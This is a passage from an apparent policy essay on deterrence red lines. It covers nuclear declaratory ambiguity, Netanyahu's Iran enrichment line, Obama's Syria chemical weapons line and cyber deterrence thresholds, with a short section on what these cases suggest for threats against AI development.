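The adversary can estimate the first four before a crisis starts. A president's hint about nuclear weapons shouldn't change those estimates, because a president who was bluffing would make the same hint. It does change the fifth, because the adversary knows that a president who has made the threat will look weak at home and abroad if the attack comes and the president doesn't follow through. The threat therefore deters by making the president more likely to use nuclear weapons if the attack happens anyway. Sagan calls this the commitment trap, because leaders may feel bound to carry out a threat against their better judgment.

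Suppose that without a nuclear threat there is a 10 per cent chance of a chemical attack, and a 5 per cent chance that the president would answer one with nuclear weapons. The chance of nuclear use is then 0.5 per cent. If a threat cuts the chance of an attack to 4 per cent but raises the chance of nuclear retaliation against one to 50 per cent, the chance of nuclear use rises to 2 per cent, even though the threat prevents most attacks. On these numbers, the threat is worth making only if using nuclear weapons would do less than four times as much harm as a chemical attack. Sagan expected the harm to be very great, because the first nuclear strike since 1945 would push other countries to build nuclear weapons.

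No president since 1945 has faced exactly this choice, so Sagan turns to the Cuban missile crisis for evidence that leaders feel bound by their threats. In September 1962, before he knew of any Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if such missiles appeared there. The threat was vague and came too late to deter Moscow, which had already decided to send them. When the missiles were discovered in October, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said "we don't care", but that after his warning he had to do something. The case shows that even an ambiguous warning can weigh on the person who gave it. It is weaker evidence about nuclear retaliation, since Kennedy chose a naval blockade, a far milder response than the air attack he had considered.

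Officials in the Clinton administration hoped that ambiguity would give them what Sagan calls "wiggle room", so that no president would be committed in advance. Sagan replies that a threat adds nothing to an adversary's fear if it doesn't bind the president at all. He also doubts that a large government can keep its officials' statements ambiguous. In April 1996 a Pentagon official said that a nuclear bomb would be "the weapon of choice" against a suspected chemical weapons plant in Libya. Within weeks the Pentagon had to deny that it was considering such an attack. In 1998 the general in charge of US nuclear forces told reporters that it was now policy that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. He tried to restore the ambiguity in the same interview, but the press reported his first statement.

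After Bush and Baker revealed in their memoirs that they had never meant to use nuclear weapons in the Gulf War, any later president who made similarly vague threats risked seeming to bluff too. Sagan predicted that future leaders who wanted to deter a chemical attack would therefore make more explicit nuclear threats, which would be harder to back out of. Michael Krepon points out in *The Commitment Trap* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) that a president who fails to carry out a threat invites new adversaries to call America's bluff and gives allies reason to doubt its protection.

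Sagan's remedy was for American leaders to say "loudly and often" that they did not need nuclear weapons to punish a chemical or biological attack, and that conventional retaliation would be certain, swift and devastating. Officials could keep to this line more easily, and a president would be willing to act on it. Sagan admitted that giving up the nuclear threat would weaken deterrence somewhat. He thought the loss would be small for the most terrible attacks, because an adversary planning to kill thousands of people in a city would fear a nuclear response whatever American leaders had said.

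### The case for leaving the answer open

Victor Utgoff, a defence analyst, defended the existing policy in *Don’t Rule It In and Don’t Rule It Out* (Utgoff). He doubted that conventional weapons could always achieve what Sagan expected. An enemy would hide its leaders and its remaining weapons, and conventional bombing might not quickly inflict as much harm as biological attacks on a dozen cities, which could kill millions.

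Utgoff also thought Sagan exaggerated the effect of what presidents say beforehand. After an attack on that scale, the public would feel "white-hot anger", and leaders would want to stop the next attack and to show that such weapons don't win wars. Nuclear retaliation might then seem almost compulsory, even if the United States had promised never to use it. He concluded that a promise of restraint could mislead an enemy into launching an attack that ended in nuclear war.

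The two men therefore disagree about where the pressure to retaliate comes from. If, in the earlier example, the attack itself would create a 50 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation even without a threat, the chance of nuclear use would be 5 per cent. A threat that cut the chance of an attack from 10 to 4 per cent and raised the chance of retaliation only to 60 per cent would reduce the chance of nuclear use to 2.4 per cent. Utgoff's argument is strongest for huge biological attacks, and Sagan's for attacks serious enough to make a president consider nuclear weapons but not serious enough for the president to use them without a prior threat. A government that makes one vague threat against both kinds of attack can reduce the chance of nuclear use in the first case but risks increasing it in the second.

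Utgoff did not want an explicit nuclear threat either. Such a threat would suggest to other countries that they too needed nuclear weapons against chemical and biological attack, and it would imply that the United States could never give up its own. He preferred a policy that could emphasise nuclear retaliation in a crisis and play it down afterwards. He answered the charge that Bush's bluff had undermined the threat by arguing that a president who decided against nuclear retaliation could have decided the other way, and might have changed his mind after a devastating attack. He conceded that shifting emphasis reduces credibility somewhat.

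An adversary who reads the memoirs learns what Bush planned in December 1990, before any attack, but can't be sure what a different president would do after one. The same uncertainty would exist if the United States said nothing, which supports Sagan's view that the fear of nuclear retaliation doesn't depend much on hints.

### The wording from 2010 to 2026

In 1995 the United States renewed a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, unless they attacked alongside a nuclear-armed state. Officials then argued that a chemical or biological attack would release the United States from the promise. In April 1996 it signed a treaty protocol promising not to use nuclear weapons against members of an African nuclear-weapon-free zone. The same day, a White House official told reporters that the protocol would "not limit options" if a member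 attacked with weapons of mass destruction.

The Obama administration came closest to Sagan's proposal in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the document that sets out an administration's nuclear policy. The administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that were complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If those states used chemical or biological weapons, it threatened a devastating conventional response instead, though it reserved the right to reconsider if biological weapons became more dangerous. It kept open the option of using nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances" against nuclear-armed states and states that were breaking the treaty.

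The first Trump administration broadened the meaning of that phrase in 2018. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, the administration's review said extreme circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", a category broad enough to include a cyberattack. It also said the administration would "retain some ambiguity" about the precise circumstances that might lead to a nuclear response.

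President Biden had favoured a narrower policy, under which the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons would be to deter or answer a nuclear attack. His administration considered this and a "no first use" policy, a promise never to use nuclear weapons first in a conflict, but its 2022 review adopted neither. The Blaze's *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats* quotes the review's statement that nuclear weapons also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". The headline is misleading, since Washington had never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. The administration still kept a "goal of moving toward a sole purpose declaration", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026).

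Allies were part of the reason. In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia were among the governments lobbying Biden not to adopt no first use. Some allies live beside much stronger neighbours and worry about a non-nuclear invasion or missile attack. By pledging no first use, the United States would be telling those neighbours that such an attack carried no nuclear risk. Allies have not always opposed the policy. In 1998 Germany's government raised the idea of no first use within NATO, and Washington rejected it, arguing that the alliance needed the option of using nuclear weapons first.

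Supporters of no first use answer that a president is unlikely to start a nuclear war over a conventional attack on an ally, so the threat of first use frightens adversaries less than allies hope. They also worry that the threat gives an adversary reason to fear a surprise strike during a crisis. Sagan warned that an enemy that fears losing its leaders in a sudden nuclear attack may give field officers authority to use chemical or biological weapons, which makes an accidental launch more likely.

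China's declared policy is a clear alternative to ambiguity. A 2019 Chinese defence paper, excerpted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), commits Beijing to no first use "at any time and under any circumstances". The wording is precise, but nobody can inspect a government's intentions, and a leader who was losing a war could quickly abandon the pledge. Clearer wording can't settle whether adversaries would believe the promise, which is what much of the dispute over no first use is about.

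The second Trump administration has kept the 2018 position. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no formal posture review because the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "was very good". The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) also recommends keeping the first-use option and the ambiguity about when the United States would take it.

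The plans behind the declared policy are changing, however. The Pentagon has been conducting a less formal review of nuclear strategy, which five former officials and analysts described as "close hold" in *Trump's nuclear review* (Creedon, Edelman and colleagues, 2026). According to Breaking Defense, Colby also spoke of a "relook" at the employment guidance, the instructions for how commanders would use the weapons (*Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026).

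In August, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said that the review would recommend more limited nuclear options but leave declaratory policy unchanged, as Liang (2026) reported in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. Colby argued that a president might refuse to order a strike if the only one available would cause a catastrophe out of proportion to the dispute. A smaller strike would be easier to order, which would make the threat more believable. Correll said that more such weapons would make adversaries less willing to use their own. By Sagan's logic, the same change also makes American nuclear use more likely if deterrence fails. An adversary who reads only the public policy would see no difference, because the 2018 wording covers both small and very large strikes.

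### Which attacks are easy to recognise

Through all these changes, no administration has had to explain what counts as a nuclear attack, because a nuclear explosion is almost unmistakable. On 28 January 1991 American aircraft hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the blast was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments contacted Washington to ask whether it was nuclear. Ten days later a British commando who saw a huge conventional bomb go off announced over an open radio that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait". These false alarms could have been dangerous if they had reached Iraqi officers with orders to retaliate. But they were mistakes of fact that governments could check, and nobody had to decide whether the explosions met a definition of a nuclear attack.

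Chemical weapons are also a distinct category, as Schelling's example of poison gas suggests, but a chemical attack can kill a handful of people or thousands. Sagan doubted that any president would answer a very small one with nuclear weapons. An adversary might therefore keep casualties low, hoping to stay below the American threshold. A biological attack is even harder to classify because it may look like a natural outbreak, and one enemy of the United States could stage an attack so that another is blamed.

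The threshold for "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" depends entirely on how serious the attack is. In legal terms it is a standard, which a president would apply after the attack, probably within days. An adversary planning such an attack has to guess whether the United States would count it as strategic as well as how it would respond, while an adversary planning a nuclear attack has to guess only the response. The United States can be vague about lesser attacks partly because a nuclear attack, the worst kind, needs no definition. A government that wants to deter a rival's AI research has no comparable event on which to base its threat.

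## Public red lines over Iran's uranium and Syria's chemical weapons

A country can work towards a nuclear bomb for years before it has one to test, so a government that wants to stop it in time has to choose an earlier threshold. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly set one for Iran in a speech in September 2012. For more than a year afterwards, international inspectors published figures showing how close Iran was to it. A month before Netanyahu's speech, President Barack Obama had announced a red line over the use of chemical weapons that Syria already had. Syria crossed it within about a year.

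### Netanyahu's line at the United Nations

A uranium bomb needs a high concentration of uranium-235, a form of the metal that makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, 3 to 5 per cent of typical reactor fuel and about 90 per cent of weapons-grade material. Iran raises the concentration, or enriches the uranium, by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. Most of the work goes into reaching the first few per cent. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If the process loses none of those 7, it has to remove 800 other atoms to reach 3.5 per cent, another 165 to reach 20 per cent, and only about 27 more to reach 90 per cent.

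At the UN General Assembly on 27 September 2012, Netanyahu drew a red line across a drawing of a bomb. He placed the line before the end of the "second stage" of Iran's enrichment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Full Text of Netanyahu's U.N. Address* (2012). At the end of that stage, Iran would have enough 20 per cent uranium for one bomb if it enriched the material further. He expected Iran to finish the stage by the following spring or summer.

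He chose enrichment because other people could see it. He said Iran could build a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, but enrichment took thousands of centrifuges in large plants, which he called "the only nuclear installations that we can definitely see and credibly target". He also noted that his figures came from public reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plants.

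Obama had drawn his line at a later stage of the process, an actual weapon. Hymans and Gratias (2013), in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, argue that Netanyahu's position implicitly treats a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium as equivalent to a bomb. Iran would still have had to design a warhead and fit it to a missile. Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann (2013), in *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran*, cite an estimate by Leon Panetta, the former US defence secretary, that this would take two to three years in all. Netanyahu replied that nobody could be sure of detecting those later steps. Intelligence agencies had taken more than two years to notice an enrichment plant under a mountain.

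Netanyahu spoke of a clear line but gave no figure in kilograms in the speech. BICOM, a pro-Israel research group in London, put the implied quantity at about 225 kg of uranium gas, and the Israeli news site Ynet reported expert estimates of about 250 kg. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), a US think tank, noted unconfirmed reports of 240 kg but thought the true figure might be nearer 200 kg, depending on how Iran arranged its centrifuges. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Update on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2013) used 155 kg, which is about 230 kg when the fluorine in the gas is included, as it is in the other estimates. Altman and Miller warn against confusing how explicit a red line is with how precise it is, and Netanyahu's was very explicit but only fairly precise.

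### How Iran's stock moved

When Netanyahu spoke, Iran had just over 90 kg of the 20 per cent gas and was making about 15 kg a month, according to BICOM. At that rate it would have reached 225 kg around May 2013. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013) put the stock at 182 kg that May, and the agency's November report put it at about 196 kg. The other rows come from the changes since the previous quarter given in these two reports.

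| IAEA report | 20% gas produced in total | Amount still in gas form |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 280 kg | 167 kg |
| May 2013 | 324 kg | 182 kg |
| August 2013 | 373 kg | about 186 kg |
| November 2013 | 410 kg | about 196 kg |

Iran kept making the gas but turned more than half of it into a solid oxide, which it used to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Netanyahu had not said in his speech whether the oxide counted. According to Arms Control Wonk, a former Israeli intelligence official said in April 2013 that Iran could turn the oxide back into gas within days, which implied that Iran had already crossed the line. Davenport and colleagues thought that turning it back could take one to two weeks, that Iran might lose as much as 60 per cent of the material, and that inspectors would probably notice. Even with that loss, the 142 kg Iran had converted by May would have yielded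 about 57 kg of gas and brought the stock to 239 kg, which is above some estimates of the line and just below others.

Iran came even closer that autumn. Between 20 August and 5 November it continued to enrich but stopped converting gas, partly for maintenance. Analysts and diplomats told Ynet that the stock had perhaps risen well above 200 kg before Iran hurriedly reduced it in time for the November report. If the threshold was 200 kg, Iran may have crossed it for a few weeks without being attacked. A Western diplomat said there were rumours that the stock had got "quite high – though not over the 'red line'", and thought the decision to bring it down was political. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment said Iran did not want to provoke an Israeli attack.

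A rival that believes a threat and knows where the line is should advance almost to the line and stop, and Iran did roughly that. But other motives could have produced the same figures. Iran had already begun converting gas by May 2012, four months before the speech, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. It may have been responding to press reports that Israel had privately set a similar line, or it may have wanted reactor fuel. By late 2013 it also had a new president, Hassan Rouhani, whose negotiations for sanctions relief gave him another reason to avoid an alarming report. The hurried conversion that November is still good evidence that Iranian officials were watching the number.

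### What the line left open

While the 20 per cent stock stayed below the line, Iran expanded other parts of the programme. Between February and May 2013 it added 886 ordinary centrifuges at its main plant, Natanz, and raised the number of advanced ones from 180 to 689. The Bipartisan Policy Center, which favoured more pressure on Iran, said Iran was slowing some parts of the programme and speeding up others "to evade red lines". It estimated that the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, by the fastest route, fell from 60 days in November 2011 to 28 days a year later and 20 days in May 2013.

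Iran was therefore getting closer to a bomb by a more important measure than the one Netanyahu had chosen. He cared about the size of the 20 per cent stock because it affected how quickly Iran could produce weapons-grade material, but so did the number and quality of the centrifuges. The Washington Institute observed that Iran had so many centrifuges that its far larger stock of 3.5 per cent uranium had become "a crucial part of the calculation". Netanyahu's line didn't cover the centrifuges, the 3.5 per cent stock or the reactor Iran was building at Arak, which would produce plutonium, the other material used in nuclear bombs.

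These gaps were less dangerous in practice than they could have been. By November 2013 Iran had installed 1,008 advanced centrifuges at Natanz but had not put uranium gas into any of them, and it had no plant for extracting plutonium. Iran had been adding centrifuges for years, so the growth in 2013 does not prove that it was trying to get around Netanyahu's line.

The line may also have conceded low-level enrichment to Iran. The UN Security Council had required Iran to suspend all enrichment, but BICOM inferred from the speech that Israel would not attack if Iran enriched only to low levels. Naming one forbidden quantity implies that smaller quantities are safe. Netanyahu's office tried to keep up the pressure while Iran remained below the line. In early 2013, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, his office said that Iran was advancing "quickly to the red line".

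### From the 2013 deal to the strikes

On 24 November 2013 Iran and six world powers agreed an interim deal, which took effect on 20 January 2014, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2014). Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent and agreed to dilute or convert the gas it had already enriched to that level. A fuller agreement in 2015 capped Iran's enrichment level and total stock, so inspectors now measured Iran against limits it had accepted. President Trump withdrew the United States from that agreement in 2018, and Iran then broke the limits one after another. In April 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent, a level Netanyahu had not mentioned in his speech.

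American officials responded with looser language. President Biden promised that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon "on my watch", and his envoy, Robert Malley, said that Washington would not sit idly by if Iran got "too close for comfort". Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* quotes both remarks in discussing which lines Biden might draw. In August 2024, Noronha's *Blocking the Breakout* was still urging Washington to "identify, declare, and enforce" a line. The American Interest's *Why "Red Lines" Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argued that there had already been too many, and that governments damaged their own credibility by constantly moving them.

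Iran's stock of 20 per cent uranium alone passed the 2012 quantity in early 2022. Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants until 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. By then Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick if enriched further. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Nuclear sites were attacked again in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

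Israel was not enforcing the 2012 line with these attacks. It had let more than three years pass after Iran exceeded the quantity set in that line, and Netanyahu justified the first strikes by saying that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had begun taking steps to turn it into weapons. The attacks do confirm one part of his argument from 2012, that a state with a strong air force can find and hit large enrichment plants. They cannot show whether the line worked while it was in force, because too much had changed, including the collapse of a treaty-like agreement that for a time had restrained Iran more tightly than the line had.

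The attacks also ended the IAEA's measurements of the stock. Its estimate of 440.9 kg is for 13 June 2025, and the agency can no longer establish the stock's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025. The agency has never inspected the Isfahan plant and does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported. Western governments accuse Tehran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran answers that it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring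 cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reported. A government that now set a new red line in kilograms could not tell whether Iran had crossed it.

### Obama's line over Syria

On 20 August 2012, in the second year of Syria's civil war, a reporter at the White House asked Obama whether he might use the military to secure the country's chemical weapons. Obama answered that a red line for him would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this "would change my calculus". He specified the type of weapon, but not the amount that would cross the line or how he would respond.

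Obama's vagueness about the amount soon mattered. World Politics Review's *The Realist Prism* describes how evidence of small-scale use of sarin, a nerve agent, drew attention back to his words. In June 2013 the White House concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons several times and killed 100 to 150 people. Obama promised the rebels more military support but did not attack. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could have inferred that small attacks did not amount to "a whole bunch".

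On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, an area of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. The US government put the death toll at 1,429, though other counts were much lower. Obama prepared to strike, and France was ready to join him. On 29 August the British parliament voted against taking part. Two days later Obama said he had decided to use force but would first ask Congress for approval, where he looked likely to lose. Russia then offered to help place Syria's chemical weapons under international control, and on 14 September Washington and Moscow agreed a plan to destroy them. Congress never voted on the strike. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships carried the last of these out of the country in June 2014.

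Many people regard the episode as the standard example of a president losing credibility. Obama set a red line, Assad crossed it with a massacre, and the United States did not strike. Assad's forces soon began using chlorine, which was not among the declared stocks because it has ordinary industrial uses. In April 2017 they used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun, so they must have kept some or made more. Tertrais (2018) noted in *Syria* that several chlorine attacks had been reported since late 2017. *The Thick Red Line* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2017) leaves open whether American policy was wise but calls its execution "bungled" because it needlessly harmed relations with France.

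Obama's defenders point to the 1,300 tonnes. Air strikes could have punished Assad, but they would have destroyed few of the chemicals and might have released some of them. On this reading, the threat failed to deter the attack on Ghouta but then succeeded as compellence, since it is hard to see why Assad would have given up most of his arsenal if he thought an attack impossible. Altman has argued that a violator fears retaliation most just after crossing a line, and that a threatener who moves quickly can win concessions in return for holding back. Obama's vague wording helped. He had promised only to change his calculus, so he could accept a deal without strictly breaking his word, although most listeners had heard a promise to strike and judged him by that.

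The two readings are compatible. The threat was credible enough in September 2013 to extract a large concession, and it faded after the ships left. Later events also count against the idea that a strike in 2013 would have solved the problem. President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack. A year later Syrian forces killed dozens of people with chlorine at Douma, and the United States struck again, this time with Britain and France. A small punishment for one attack evidently did not deter the next, although Assad may have weighed each attack differently, and nobody knows how many others he decided against.

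### Choosing where to draw a line

In *Drawing Red Lines Right* (2014), Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, advised governments against leaving both the threshold and the consequences vague, as Obama had done. Tertrais also discussed the risk that a clear line will look like permission for everything short of it, as BICOM thought Netanyahu's did. His advice leaves a government two reasonable options, a clear line with an unspecified response or a vaguer line with a definite one. Bush's 1991 letter to Saddam Hussein was close to the first.

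In *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2017), Altman and Miller asked where in a nuclear programme a government should draw a red line. They compared the possible points, using historical cases including Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran to examine which of Altman's four weaknesses a state could exploit at each.

States can easily dispute what a ban on nuclear weapons covers. In 1968 Israel told American negotiators that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, explained that a weapon nobody had tested or announced would not count as introduced. Bans on seeking a bomb are even vaguer. Altman and Miller compared two scholarly lists of countries that had pursued nuclear weapons and found that, even with decades of hindsight, the lists differed on five countries, including Argentina, Egypt and Taiwan.

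A nuclear test is much easier to recognise, but a state can build bombs without testing them, as Pakistan did for about a decade. A limit on enrichment can be exact. In 1984 President Reagan asked Pakistan not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent. The limit was precise enough for officials to know that Pakistan had exceeded it, but Washington kept sending aid because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Banning whole types of plant avoids arguments about percentages, but a country can hide a centrifuge plant, and a ban on extracting plutonium does not stop it from making bombs with uranium.

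Each of these lines has a weakness, and governments have to decide which weakness to accept. The historical cases cannot show how often each kind of line works, and Altman and Miller caution that a state may cross a weak line for reasons unrelated to its weakness. Pakistan, for example, had little reason to fear the consequences. Lebovic (2016) makes a broader criticism in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, arguing that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb "focused unduly on setting a red line" and that a preference for tangible indicators distracted governments from what Iran wanted. A kilogram limit is easy to check, but two countries with the same amount of uranium may have very different plans for it.

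### Iran as a precedent for AI

A threat against AI development would resemble Netanyahu's red line over Iran, which concerned progress towards a capability. The red line over Syria concerned an attack, as most nuclear and cyber threats do. Uranium enrichment and AI research both have peaceful uses, so a threatener has to allow some of the activity and forbid it only beyond a certain point. Both also rely on large, fixed facilities that a threatener can target.

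The precedent is encouraging in one respect, because Iran held its stock below a publicly known level for over a year while enriching continuously, and outsiders could follow its progress every quarter. But that depended on inspectors with regular access and on decades of physics that had established roughly how much uranium a bomb needs. Nobody knows how much computing power or automation would produce superintelligence, and governments have not yet agreed how to check a limit on either.

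Even with those advantages, Netanyahu's line missed much of what mattered. Better centrifuges would have let Iran do more with the same stock of uranium. A limit on the size of AI training runs could fail in a similar way, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. Responding to a violation would also take time. The Washington Institute noted in 2013 that inspectors visited Iran's plants only every week or two and would then need time to confirm a violation. Governments would need more time to agree on what to do, as they just had over Syria. That year, Iran's fastest route to enough uranium for a bomb took about three weeks, so these delays could have used up much of the warning time. An AI project that had begun to automate its own research might leave even less time.

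## Cyber deterrence and its unwritten thresholds

No government has set a red line for cyberattacks as exact as the one Netanyahu drew for Iran's uranium. For more than a decade, the United States and its allies have said that a sufficiently harmful cyberattack could bring a military response, but they won't say how harmful it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja count this as a success for ambiguity because no rival has taken down the US power grid. Espionage, theft and extortion by rivals and criminals have continued steadily over the same period. One American president has also tried listing the targets that were off limits.

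### What the United States and NATO have said

In 2011 the Obama administration announced that it would respond to hostile acts in cyberspace as it would to any other threat to the country. A military official told the Wall Street Journal that if someone shut down the American grid, "maybe we will put a missile down one of your smokestacks".

The first Trump administration extended the warning to nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* defined the "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" that might bring a nuclear response as including attacks on the population or infrastructure of the United States and its allies and partners, and attacks on US or allied nuclear forces and the systems that control them or warn of an attack. The definition doesn't mention cyberattacks, but it allows that other attacks might count too.

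An earlier draft was more explicit. It suggested that a cyberattack on nuclear command and control could warrant nuclear retaliation, according to the National Security Archive's *Cyber brief cybersecurity deterrence* (2018). The Benton Institute's *Pentagon Suggests Countering Devastating Cyberattacks With Nuclear Arms* reports that current and former officials understood the draft to also cover the most crippling cyberattacks on American infrastructure. When the final version came out, the Pentagon's policy chief, John Rood, declined to discuss "hypotheticals" such as a massive cyberattack, as *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018) reported. Rood's colleague Patrick Shanahan called the new wording "stabilizing".

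NATO has been just as careful not to name a threshold. Under Article 5 of its founding treaty, the allies treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, and in 2014 they agreed that a cyberattack could qualify. A NATO official, Sorin Ducaru, said there was "no predetermined threshold", according to Breaking Defense's *NATOs hews to strategic ambiguity on cyber deterrence* (2014). In an article reposted as Strategic Study India's *Why cyber space matters as much to Nato* (2018), Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, wrote that the threshold had to stay "deliberately vague" because naming it would invite attacks just below it.

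By 2021 the allies were worried about attackers who kept each attack well below the threshold. At their Brussels summit they declared that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might amount to an armed attack, and that they would decide case by case, as Overt Defense's *NATO* (2021) reported. This addressed salami tactics, since an attacker could no longer assume that each small attack would be judged on its own. David van Weel, another NATO official, said there was still "no set bar" and that this would itself deter, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *With Russian hackers in mind, NATO takes hard look at cyber strategy*. But with a cumulative threshold, the allies have to decide which attack triggers a response, and that attack may be no worse than the ones they let pass.

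Albania came closest to testing the policy in 2022, when hackers whom investigators linked to Iran disrupted its government's online services. According to Wiedemar's *NATO Article 5 collective defense in cyberspace*, this was the only cyber campaign against a member to prompt a major public discussion of Article 5. Albania expelled Iran's diplomats, but Prime Minister Edi Rama decided not to ask the allies to invoke the article.

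The second Trump administration promised a tougher approach in the White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March. It criticised earlier governments for "ambiguous strategies" and promised not to confine its responses "to the 'cyber' realm". However, it named no threshold and did not match any response to any kind of attack. Instead, it cited the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as operations that US cyber forces had supported. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy offered only high-level outlines and was published without the promised action plan. Adversaries can learn from the strategy that the United States is willing to act, but not which attacks would lead it to do so.

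### Biden's list of sixteen sectors

In May 2021 criminals broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. They used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid about $4.4 million. Earlier that month, a senior Justice Department official had called ransomware a potential "cyber weapon of mass destruction" (Handler, Schroeder and Herr, 2021, *Cyber Security as Counter-Terrorism*). The attackers appeared to be based in Russia, though President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government had directed them.

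Biden met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits to attack. They were the sectors Washington already classed as critical, including energy, water, health care, finance and food. Biden told reporters that the United States would respond with its own cyber operations if Russia violated these norms. He also said governments should act against ransomware gangs on their territory.

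The list specified targets but set no threshold of harm, so it did not distinguish a regional blackout from a stolen password at an electricity company. It was also extremely broad, since one of the 16 sectors, "commercial facilities", includes hotels, casinos and shopping centres. No president could punish every attack on so much of the economy, and Putin had no reason to think Biden would try.

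About two weeks later, a Russian-speaking gang called REvil attacked customers of Kaseya, an American software company, and locked the files of up to 1,500 businesses around the world. Biden called Putin and told reporters there would be consequences. In September another gang, BlackMatter, attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa. BlackMatter had publicly promised to spare critical infrastructure, but when the cooperative's negotiators pointed out that food was on the American list, the gang replied that the cooperative did not fall under its rules.

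Pressure on the gangs grew. In October Reuters reported that the United States and its partners had hacked REvil's servers and forced it offline. In January 2022 Russia arrested 14 suspected members at Washington's request, and US officials said one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack. Cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The FBI received 870 ransomware complaints from organisations in the critical sectors in 2022 and 1,193 in 2023. The complaints came from 14 of the 16 sectors each year. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, but criminals were not treating the sectors as off limits.

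The list's effect on the Russian state is harder to judge. No publicly known Russian attack has caused serious damage to American infrastructure since 2021, even while Washington was arming Ukraine. In one of the smaller incidents, in January 2024, hackers made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas. The security company Mandiant tied the group that took credit to Russian military intelligence. Water was on Biden's list, but the tank overflowed for less than an hour. Washington responded publicly six months later by sanctioning two members of the group. That response was proportionate to the harm, and it confirmed that the real threshold was much higher than the list suggested.

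### Why nobody has taken down the grid

The absence of a blackout is good evidence for deterrence only if an attack would otherwise have been likely. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that American threats protect the grid. If they do, the observer expects a 95 per cent chance of fifteen years without a blackout. If they do not, other obstacles still give an 80 per cent chance. Fifteen years without a blackout should then raise the observer's confidence in the threats only to 54 per cent. If the other obstacles were weaker and gave only a 20 per cent chance, confidence should rise to 83 per cent.

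One obstacle is that blacking out a country is difficult. In December 2015 Russian hackers caused the first publicly confirmed blackout from a cyberattack, cutting off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had spent months inside the electricity companies' networks, yet engineers restored power within about six hours, partly by working switches by hand. A more automated attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. An attacker who wanted to cause a much larger blackout in the United States would face thousands of electricity companies with different equipment. But difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. In 2003 a software fault and a few power lines touching trees in Ohio led to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A skilled attacker might be able to start a similar chain of failures.

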